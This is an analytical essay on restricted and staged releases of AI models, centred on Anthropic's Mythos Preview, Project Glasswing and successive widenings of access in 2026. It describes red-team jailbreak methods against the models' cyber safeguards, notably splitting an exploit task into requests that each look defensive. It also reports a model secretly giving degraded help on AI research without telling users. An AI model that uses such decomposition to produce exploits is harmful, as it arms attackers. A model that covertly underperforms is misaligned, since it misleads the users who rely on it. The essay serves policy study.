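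OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that it could not know about every threat. GPT-2 might have been of little use to criminals, or OpenAI might have been unable to see what they were doing with it. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* shows that the second explanation is possible. It describes an experiment in which Max Weiss used the smallest GPT-2 to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. Between 26 and 30 October 2019, days before the final release, a bot submitted 1,001 of them to a federal website, where they made up 55% of all comments. Survey participants could identify them only about half the time, no better than guessing. Weiss did this as research and withdrew the comments, but a lobbyist could have submitted comments this way without OpenAI finding out.

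Critics doubted that GPT-2's staged release explained the lack of reported misuse. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, though it might set a precedent. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated an open version, thought that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large models were the best tools for detecting their own text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many machine learning researchers saw the original announcement as a deliberate attempt at hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it.

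The critics seem right about GPT-2, but their objections apply less to a hosted model. Anthropic could inspect much of what people did with Mythos Preview, and rivals could not reproduce it in a few months with a small team.

### A different model under the same name

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on two simulated networks. The model took over The Last Ones, a corporate network that requires a 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. In May the institute repeated the test with a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, the increase from three to six is weak evidence of improvement.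 The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that network before.

Both versions were called Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that Glasswing members had used the stronger one since 7 April, while some early tests used a weaker internal version. The institute's first result therefore understated the capabilities of the model that about 50 organisations could already use. The confusion also affected the public argument about whether the model was overhyped. Tests of the weaker version put it very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On Epoch AI's combined index of cybersecurity benchmarks, the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

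In this case the testers' version changed while the members' version apparently did not. But a developer could just as easily replace the model in an access tier with a better one. The tier's name and membership would stay the same, and nobody would announce wider access, but members would have a more dangerous model than the one the developer tested when it set the rules. Developers could prevent this confusion by publishing the exact version used in each test and each tier.

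A model's performance also depends on how much computing it uses. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its April test, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. A member with a larger token budget might therefore get more out of the same version than the institute did.

### What outsiders can check

People who can't use a restricted model have to rely on what its developer, testers and users publish. Patches are the best evidence, because anyone can examine the corrected code. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but it published a dozen early so that others could judge the model's work. Stenberg later posted the full report on curl. Examples like these can prove that a model found difficult flaws, but not how often it failed or how many false alarms people had to discard first.

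Most of the evidence from Glasswing also became public slowly. Anthropic follows the industry custom of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This protects people who have not yet updated their software, and abandoning it would be reckless. But a flaw reported on the day of the April announcement could stay secret until early July, after Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. Members could also say little about their work until Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms in May, Tech Brew reported. Outsiders therefore could not examine much of what members had found before the general release.

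In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security. He complained that Anthropic's figures look odd and that the company just asks people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The evidence on that is mixed, as the curl example shows, though Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting them. His complaint about trust is stronger, because the much fuller detail Anthropic had promised once patches were widely in use would come too late to influence the launch.

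According to its system card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic also supported two new academic benchmarks for exploit development. However, outsiders can see less of these results than they can for other models. For ExploitBench, the complete records of other models' attempts are public, but Epoch AI could get only average scores for the version of Mythos Preview that members used. Researchers can rank the models by average score, but they need the records to check whether an exploit worked.

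Testers and members also depend on the developer for access, which may make them reluctant to criticise it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it if they published unflattering results. Glasswing's record supports this worry only slightly. The harshest criticism came from Stenberg, who had no access to lose, but Cloudflare, which did have access, publicly reported the erratic refusals and the broken patches.

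A board might do more good by changing who takes part in a limited release. OpenAI's partners in 2019 were academic researchers, and most of them were looking for ways that GPT-2 could cause harm. Glasswing's members were mainly companies securing their own products, so they produced thousands of bug reports and very little research on misuse.

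## How much time a restriction buys

A bug report from a Glasswing member makes software safer only if someone fixes the flaw before attackers get a model that can also find it. In August, Anthropic said the programme gave defenders "a window of time" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. The value of the restriction depends on how long that window lasted and what defenders did during it.

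### The case for a temporary restriction

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once one developer has reached it. Tracking the most advanced models means watching a few enormous data centres, but stopping terrorists from using AI to attack a power grid means restricting a fixed ability that more people can afford every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. A permanent restriction would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

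Toner instead proposes using the delay to prepare. An "adaptation buffer" is the period between the best models gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available, when defenders know what is coming. They can use the new model to find flaws. They can also train the staff of power and water companies, plan for recovery from a major attack, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. A society can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, or by forecasting the ability so that preparation starts sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called adaptation a crucial complement to measures that change what AI systems can do.

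Toner's argument is broader than the one Landolt and colleagues make for giving defenders access first, because much of the preparation she describes doesn't require AI.

Toner admits that the buffer could be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which restrictions on new models wouldn't help with. A buffer of a few months is probably more useful in cybersecurity than in biology, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, while developing a vaccine or building a national stockpile usually takes far longer.

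### How long Mythos Preview's lead lasted

The time a restriction buys is the gap between the restricted release and the day an equal ability is available without restriction. For Mythos Preview, that period began on 7 April 2026. Several later events could mark its end, depending on what counts as equal:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 days |
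| Anthropic puts Fable 5 on general sale | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 | Around the end of July | Nearly 4 months |
| Epoch AI reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can write Firefox exploits | 29 October | Under 7 months |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | About 7 months |

GPT-5.5 came close to the weaker version of Mythos Preview, but not to the one Glasswing members had. Both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 also had safeguards against writing exploits. Someone with a good jailbreak could use part of the ability, but neither release made it freely available.

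Open-weight models are a better test because anyone can strip out their safeguards. In July, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind. But AISI cautioned that the GLM-5.2 result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 could hardly write an exploit, so a model that had caught up with it could still be far behind Mythos Preview.

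Results for Kimi K3 the same month were mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart. According to TechInformed, K3 completed a simulated network attack, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. But The Decoder reports that K3 was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, the skill that had made Mythos Preview unusual.

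By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places six to seven months behind the closed models in cybersecurity. In mid-October, that lag put it level with the closed models of mid-March to mid-April. Mythos Preview launched within that period, so the figure is too imprecise to show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with it.

There are two simple ways to project when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview. If their developers copy a sudden jump as fast as they copy ordinary progress, the usual lag of six or seven months gives October or November 2026. If they follow the longer-run trend instead, the seven or so months by which Epoch AI put Mythos Preview ahead of that trend must be added to the usual lag, which gives 13 or 14 months, or May to June 2027. Anthropic's forecast falls within this range. On 2 June, it expected many other companies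 to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's exploit tasks despite its filtered training data, which is evidence for the earlier date. But the tasks involved known flaws and included a hint, so the score is only weak evidence that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself.

The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months across general abilities since January 2026. An earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public benchmarks may make the buffer look shorter than it is.

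These figures support only rough estimates. I think the restriction bought less than seven months for attacks on flaws already disclosed or fixed, and probably between seven months and a little over a year for finding new flaws and exploiting them without help.

### What small models could already do

For finding flaws alone, the restriction may have bought very little time. Days after Anthropic's announcement, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a security company whose product works with many models, tested whether cheap open-weight models could reproduce Mythos Preview's best-known findings. One of those findings was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let a stranger take full control of a machine. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that Fort gave the faulty function to eight small or cheap models, and all eight spotted the flaw. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters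 at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder to find because it requires noticing that a comparison of two numbers gives the wrong result when they are very far apart. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem and suggested roughly the right fix. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, wrongly classified the code as robust.

Fort had already done much of the work by choosing the right function and explaining how it received data from the network. Mythos Preview had to find that function in a whole operating system. A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD's developers had fixed it. Fort reran the test with six models, three times each, on both versions of the code. All six found the flaw in the old version every time, but three also reported a flaw in the fixed version every time, so their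 results don't show that they understood the flaw. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run.

None of the other models built a working attack either. The FreeBSD flaw gave an attacker room for about 304 bytes. Mythos Preview's attack needed more than 1,000, so the model split it across 15 requests. When Fort described the space problem to the other models, they proposed different solutions, some of them plausible, but Fort did not run any.

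AISLE later answered part of the criticism with a simple program that has small models scan a whole codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that the system around the model matters more than the model, but it published the program, so others can check its results. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones, and could not exploit them as effectively.

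The restriction therefore mainly delayed exploits. That is still valuable, since an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender often needs only to know where the flaw is. But it also means organisations outside Glasswing could have started looking for many of their flaws in April with models they already had.

### What defenders fixed

Glasswing's members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. By then, more than 33,000 of the combined total had been rated high or critical. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some members answered its survey. This is a large extrapolation, and the members who replied may well have been those with the most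 to report.

Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it, which members who own their code can do quickly. Mozilla fixed all the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150, and one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. The open-source results are less encouraging. They are also easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of them. The May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of the dashboard's text published by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list.

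| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those 23 weeks, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. These figures overstate the danger, since some reports are false alarms or concern minor bugs, and Anthropic may not notice every patch.

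Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, is much more critical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results damning and counts only 217 fixes, the number in the detailed ledger behind Anthropic's dashboard. Poireault (2026) repeated that figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The figure looks too low, because Garrity's own search found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic with an entry in the standard public catalogue, and software makers usually publish such an entry once they have a fix. But even Anthropic's figure of 629 fixes is small compared with the number of flaws it has reported.

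Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the programme. Attackers never use most published flaws, so we can't tell from this number which explanation is right.

### Why patching sets the pace

After a model finds a flaw in open-source software, a reviewer has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to write and release a fix, and users have to install it. Better models find flaws faster, but most of the delay comes from these later steps.

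By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, and others were waiting because Anthropic and its reviewers lacked capacity. Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without outside review, leaving maintainers to sort them. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

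Waiting is also risky, because other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, and predicted that more such cases would follow. Two months later the ledger marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two. If other people had found most of these, attackers could have found them too, although some may be cases where Anthropic's own models reported the same bug twice.

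Suppose maintainers can patch *r* flaws a week and the restriction lasts *T* weeks. They can fix at most *r* × *T* flaws before attackers catch up, however many the model finds. At 23 patches a week, another month of restriction gives them time to fix about 100 more. Doubling the number of flaws found doesn't let them fix more, though it could help them choose which to fix first.

Partial patching also protects a program less than the totals suggest, because an attacker may need only one flaw. The 5,087 reports cover 680 projects, or about seven each. If a project has seven exploitable flaws and an independent 90% chance of fixing each one, its chance of fixing all seven is 0.9⁷, or 48%. If the chance of fixing each flaw is 50%, the chance of fixing all seven is under 1%. Maintainers can reduce the risk by fixing the worst flaws first, but a project that has fixed half its flaws may still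 be easy to attack.

Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. For many organisations, having someone with the time and authority to change the code evidently mattered more than access to Mythos.

Releasing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers. The developers of an open-source program usually publish the corrected code before every user has the update, and an attacker can compare it with the old code to see what was wrong. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the updates. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. When attackers can do this with a model they downloaded, a patch that takes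 weeks to arrive can leave users worse off in the meantime than if nobody had known about the flaw. Defenders gain more by shortening that delay than by finding many more flaws.

### When other developers don't follow

The buffer lasts until the first unrestricted release of the ability. Suppose three developers could match a dangerous model and would release their versions without restrictions after 12, 10 and 4 months. The buffer is then 4 months. If the most cautious developer waits 24 months instead of 12, it loses a year of sales but the buffer stays at 4 months. The buffer would double if the least cautious developer waited 8 months.

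A restriction is therefore most useful while one developer is ahead of all others, as Anthropic was in April, because nobody else can end the buffer. It becomes less useful as rivals get closer. OpenAI and Google also limited access to their specialised cybersecurity models, so the threat to the buffer came mainly from open-weight developers. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that open-weight models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Once an open-weight developer releases a model with a dangerous ability, a cautious company has little reason to keep blocking that ability for its own customers, and OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements in that situation.

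The developer that restricted its model first still keeps some of the benefits. The flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox stay fixed when attackers get a better model. Announcing the restriction also warns the public, which is Toner's other way to lengthen the buffer. A water company with no access to Mythos Preview still learned in April what attackers might soon be able to do. In July, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quoted AISI's warning that defenders had "a short window to prepare".

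Restricting access may also slow rivals that copy a model by training on its answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models this way, and The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at other tasks. A company that copied a public Claude model would have collected few answers about exploits, because Anthropic's classifiers blocked them. The evidence is circumstantial, and K3.1 Pro's much higher score three months later suggests that any delay was short.

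## How access is widened after the first release

Developers rarely wait for rivals to catch up before they loosen a restriction. Anthropic put a version of its restricted model on general sale nine weeks after announcing the restriction, and it kept widening access for the rest of 2026. If partial release mainly postpones risky decisions until fewer people are watching, these later steps will probably have had little testing. For each step, it helps to know whether the company published new results, whether outsiders tested the change, who decided, and whether the company could undo it.

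### DALL-E 2's six months

OpenAI widened access to DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, in stages during 2022. When it announced the model on 6 April, it gave access to about 400 people, half of them its own employees. In May it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week. In July it started inviting a million people from its waiting list, and on 28 September it removed the waiting list. By then more than 1.5 million people were using the model.

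In May, OpenAI reported that its systems had flagged under 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those as violations of its rules. That rate is low, but it counts only violations that the filters flagged, among users whom OpenAI had largely picked by hand. By September, people were making 2 million images a day, which even at that rate could have included up to 300 confirmed violations.

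OpenAI had also been rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces, because people might use them to make deepfakes. On 19 September it let users edit faces again. It said its filters had improved, but gave no figures, and it pointed to harmless uses such as trying out a new hairstyle. Four weeks earlier, Stability AI had officially published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could run without OpenAI's filters. It is hard to know how much the release influenced OpenAI, but it meant that blocking faces in DALL-E 2 protected people less than before and still inconvenienced customers.

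### The widenings compared

The main steps of 2026 and the two from 2022 are listed below. Where an entry is marked "Not identified", someone may have tested a change without publishing the result.

| Date | What changed | New results published | Outside testers | Decided by | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–September 2022 | DALL-E 2 goes from about 400 users to anyone | Share of images flagged | Experts invited before the preview | OpenAI | Yes, except for images already made |
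| 19 September 2022 | DALL-E 2 users can edit realistic faces again | Not identified | Not identified | OpenAI | Yes, with the same exception |
| April 2026 | OpenAI announces wider access to its cyber programme; a small group gets GPT-5.4-Cyber | Not identified | Not identified | OpenAI | Yes |
| May 2026 | Some protectors of critical infrastructure get GPT-5.5-Cyber | Worked examples | Not identified | OpenAI | Yes |
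| 2 June 2026 | About 150 organisations join Project Glasswing | None on safeguards | None named | Anthropic, after working with the US government and others | Yes, except for flaws already found |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 goes on general sale; Glasswing members can upgrade to Mythos 5 | Full system card | AISI, METR and others | Anthropic | Yes; suspended from 12 June to 1 July |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 lets the public search source code for flaws | Full system card | AISI | Anthropic | Yes |
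| 7 August 2026 | Fable 5 answers many more biology questions | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | None named | Anthropic | Yes |
| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI adds GPT-5.6-Cyber and two new tiers | Share of advanced requests completed | Not identified | OpenAI | Yes |
| 21 August 2026 | Enterprise customers can scan their code with Mythos 5 | None | None named | Anthropic | Yes |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 lets the public search source code for flaws | Full system card | METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan | Anthropic | Yes |
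| October 2026 | Security teams can apply for Mythos models in three tiers | Not identified | Not identified | Anthropic; the US government helps review the top tier | Yes |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launch at a lower price | Full system card | METR, among others | Anthropic | Yes |

Four of Anthropic's eight steps came with a new model, and for each of those the company published a system card and named outside testers. The other four changed who could use an existing model or what it would do. The company named no outside testers for these, and the only new figure about safeguards was the drop in biology fallbacks.

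According to the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic publishes a card with each new model and, less often, a risk report covering all its models. The latest risk report came out in August but described the situation on 15 July. A company that reports this way has no set time to publish new tests when it loosens a filter between two launches.

Scrutiny can also increase over time. Fable 5's launch widened access the most by far, and it involved much more outside testing of safeguards than the Glasswing expansion a week earlier.

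### One week in June

Anthropic changed its position on general release within a week. It wrote on 2 June, when it enlarged Glasswing, that offering Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require "highly robust safeguards", and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it called its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release".

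The condition mattered because the model could write exploits. Axios reported at the launch that in recent tests the model had needed only 31 minutes to write one for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

Neither announcement explains the difference. On 9 June Anthropic said only that it had been improving the safeguards over the past few months. At the end of June it added that it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. The added staff make rapid progress believable, but about three-quarters of that month had passed by 2 June.

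A better explanation may be that Anthropic dropped its requirement that safeguards be precise. On 2 June it said the challenge was to make them both strong and precise. A week later it launched with safeguards that it admitted were too broad, which blocked most biology and much harmless security work. Both statements could then be true, since Anthropic still lacked safeguards that were both strong and precise. This reading is a bit generous, because the sentence about what nobody had built referred to preventing misuse, not to sparing honest users.

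Anthropic had also softened what it meant by strong. In June it restated its original condition as safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". At the launch it aimed only to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch. The later standard is more realistic, and Anthropic could sensibly have used it from the start. But the company set the condition, revised it and decided it had been met, while AISI was still making progress towards a universal jailbreak.

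Anthropic was very likely preparing the launch when it published the 2 June statement, since outside testing and a system card of over 300 pages take longer than a week. A software company outside Glasswing that read the statement could reasonably have expected months to prepare, but it got seven days. This did limited harm because Fable 5 blocked requests for exploits. However, public warnings are one of the main benefits of a restriction, and this one was misleading about the timing.

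### Loosening Fable's safeguards

The biology change of 7 August was the first major loosening of Fable 5 itself. The filter learns from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a set of rules about which content to allow or block. Anthropic rewrote those rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the filter on new examples.

Anthropic reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. It also says it verified that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and professional dual-use content, but it gives no figure for how often. That figure matters more for safety, because the 85% drop could mean either that the filter has become better at telling questions apart or that it has become more lenient. Anthropic's own assessments had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a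 biological weapon, so it had good reason to publish both figures.

The change was probably still right. Blocking questions about blood tests does almost nothing to prevent weapons, and Anthropic kept blocking questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Healthcare workers and students gained a lot from the change, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the filter catches dangerous requests as well as it did before.

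Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity safeguards on a weaker model first. In July it let Opus 5 search source code for flaws, which Anthropic says was the only difference between that model's safeguards and Fable 5's. Starting with Opus 5 was fairly safe because it was much worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into exploits. On 1 September Anthropic gave the same permission to Fable 5.1, whose underlying model was far better than Opus 5 at writing exploits and somewhat better than Mythos 5. With safeguards off, that model produced a full working exploit in 98.0% of 250 attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5.

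The test results mostly support Anthropic's decision, although it looks like a slippery slope, in which a company allows something on a weak model and then cites that as a precedent for a strong one. In Anthropic's test on open-source programs, the new model found at least a crash-causing flaw in 78.7% of attempts, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5. Letting the public search for flaws with Fable 5.1 therefore added almost nothing to what they could already find with Opus 5. The new model was better at writing exploits, which Anthropic still blocked for the public.

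Anthropic also kept the block on searching compiled programs, which is how software companies usually ship their products. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The distinction is useful but imperfect, since attackers can also read open-source code.

Three outside companies attacked Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

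Trajectory Labs found a way to use the model indirectly. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as a fix, a test for the fix or an explanation of a type of flaw. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. In four sessions they got a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, which is plausible for well-known flaws. It reports no experiment to confirm this, though one would have been easy to run.

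The looser policy also changes what counts as a failure. In June, Fable 5 was suspended because of a report that a bypass had got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write demonstration code. By September, Gray Swan's attacker could get Fable 5.1 to find flaws and sometimes write inputs demonstrating them, and Anthropic recorded this as permitted behaviour. That classification was consistent with Anthropic's argument in June that such work was routine and that many weaker models could do it. But jailbreak counts from before and after the change are not fully comparable, because the definition of a jailbreak changed.

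In September, Anthropic reportedly left AISI, the UK's safety testing body, out of its pre-release evaluations of Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time AISI had been excluded from pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. AISI had come closest to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and had tested Opus 5 on simulated networks. The exclusion did not last, as AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Still, if the report is right, Anthropic loosened a cybersecurity block on its strongest public model without pre-release testing by the institute that had found the most serious weakness in the previous one.

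In November, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2, which scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also cut the price by a fifth from that of Mythos 5 and invited applications through its "recently expanded" access programmes. Claude Security, the scanner for Enterprise customers, switched to the new model as well, which Anthropic mentions in a single sentence on its product page.

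Outside readers also get used to these launches. Mowshowitz (2026), one of the few people who review each system card at length, begins *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by explaining that after so many system cards, the review concentrates on what is new. That is sensible for a long document, but a reader who compares each model only with the last one can miss how much access has widened since April.

### OpenAI's less regular path

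OpenAI has loosened some restrictions while tightening others. It began in February with mild limits on GPT-5.3-Codex, then built models with fewer restrictions for vetted users, and by August had made those models much more permissive.

Over the same period, OpenAI closed Daybreak Red, its top and most permissive tier, to individual applicants and set stricter conditions for its newest models. Each approved organisation can do more than before, but fewer kinds of users qualify. Outsiders can't tell whether exposure rose overall without knowing how many organisations have Red access.

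This is evidence that access can also narrow. But most of the tightening applied to new models, so few customers lost something they already had. A company can probably impose a strict rule on a new model more easily than it can remove an ability from one that people use every day.

### How small steps escape review

Suppose a company's policy calls for a fresh review whenever a change at least doubles exposure. Four successive increases of 50% would multiply exposure by

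1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1

without triggering a review, because the policy compares each change only with the situation just before it. The company need not be trying to avoid scrutiny. It may simply find that each step is modest and approve it for that reason.

Measuring from the last review instead fixes this. The second increase would then bring exposure to 2.25 times the reviewed level and trigger a new review. The count would restart there, and the fourth increase would trigger another.

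In practice, access has often widened in steps too large to escape such a rule. Glasswing roughly quadrupled in one step, and Fable 5 went from having no public users to being open to anyone who wanted it. DALL-E 2's audience doubled eleven times in under six months, so a rule based on doublings would have required a review about every two weeks, which is probably too often to be useful.

More realistically, exposure grows in several ways at once. A company can admit more users, permit more tasks, cut the price or put a stronger model behind the same access tier. If each of these four changes raised exposure by 50%, total exposure would again be about five times as high, but a company whose policy tracked only the number of users would record a 50% increase.

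Glasswing gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to about 200. A week later it offered members Mythos 5, which was somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview and cost $50 per million output tokens instead of $125. With four times as many members, and each dollar buying 2.5 times as much output, the programme could now buy about ten times as much output from a model of this class if average spending per organisation stayed the same. Anthropic announced these changes publicly, but described the lower price as a benefit to customers, not as a change in risk.

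None of the three main developers' policies appears to add up successive increases in exposure. OpenAI's examples of changes that can call for a new review don't include admitting more users, and Google DeepMind's approval rule sets no limit on later growth. Anthropic comes closest, because its risk reports cover all its models together and could in principle take account of every change since the previous report. However, the reports can't prevent those changes because they appear afterward.

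AI companies have written cumulative rules before. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective computing power (which counts better methods as well as more hardware) of the last one fully assessed, or once six months of improvements to training methods had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, had a similar rule. Both rules were based on how much more capable a model had become since the last assessment. A rule based on exposure would be harder to write because there is no agreed way to combine users, permissions and prices into one number, but even a running list of changes since the last full review would help.

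According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold once the right protections are in place. This is efficient as long as the protections stay the same, but if Anthropic later loosens them, it may know less than it should about how far the model is past the threshold.

### Whether the company can still stop

The main argument for widening gradually is that the developer can stop if something goes wrong. A simple example with invented numbers shows when this is valuable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model is safe and will bring 10 units of benefit, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and will cause 100 units of harm. Releasing it to everyone at once is worth

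0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

so the developer should not do it. Now suppose it first admits a tenth of the users, which exposes people to a tenth of the harm. Let *d* be the chance that a dangerous model reveals itself at this stage, and *s* the chance that the developer then stops. Stopping prevents 90 units of harm, so the gradual release is worth

−1 + 9*ds*

if one ignores the cost of making people wait. With *d* at 50% and a developer certain to stop, the release is worth 3.5. If the chance of stopping falls to 20%, it is worth −0.1, and the gradual release is no longer worth making.

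The ability to stop widening access is therefore valuable only if the developer is likely to notice a problem and act on it. Early users have been good at exposing faults in a model's work, but vetted defenders reveal little about misuse. Commercial pressure mostly affects the developer's willingness to act.

There is some evidence of that pressure. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks as saying, "Being first to put a model like this in the market matters," though he also credited Anthropic with finding a way to release it that was not reckless. Customers can also press for changes. Fable 5's system card disclosed that the model would give worse help with some AI research without notifying the user. Anthropic made the restriction visible within 48 hours, after what *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum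 LessWrong, calls "a massive negative reaction". In that case the customers were right, and the change did not make the model more dangerous. But it shows that a safeguard can change much faster when enough people complain than the biology filter did, which took two months.

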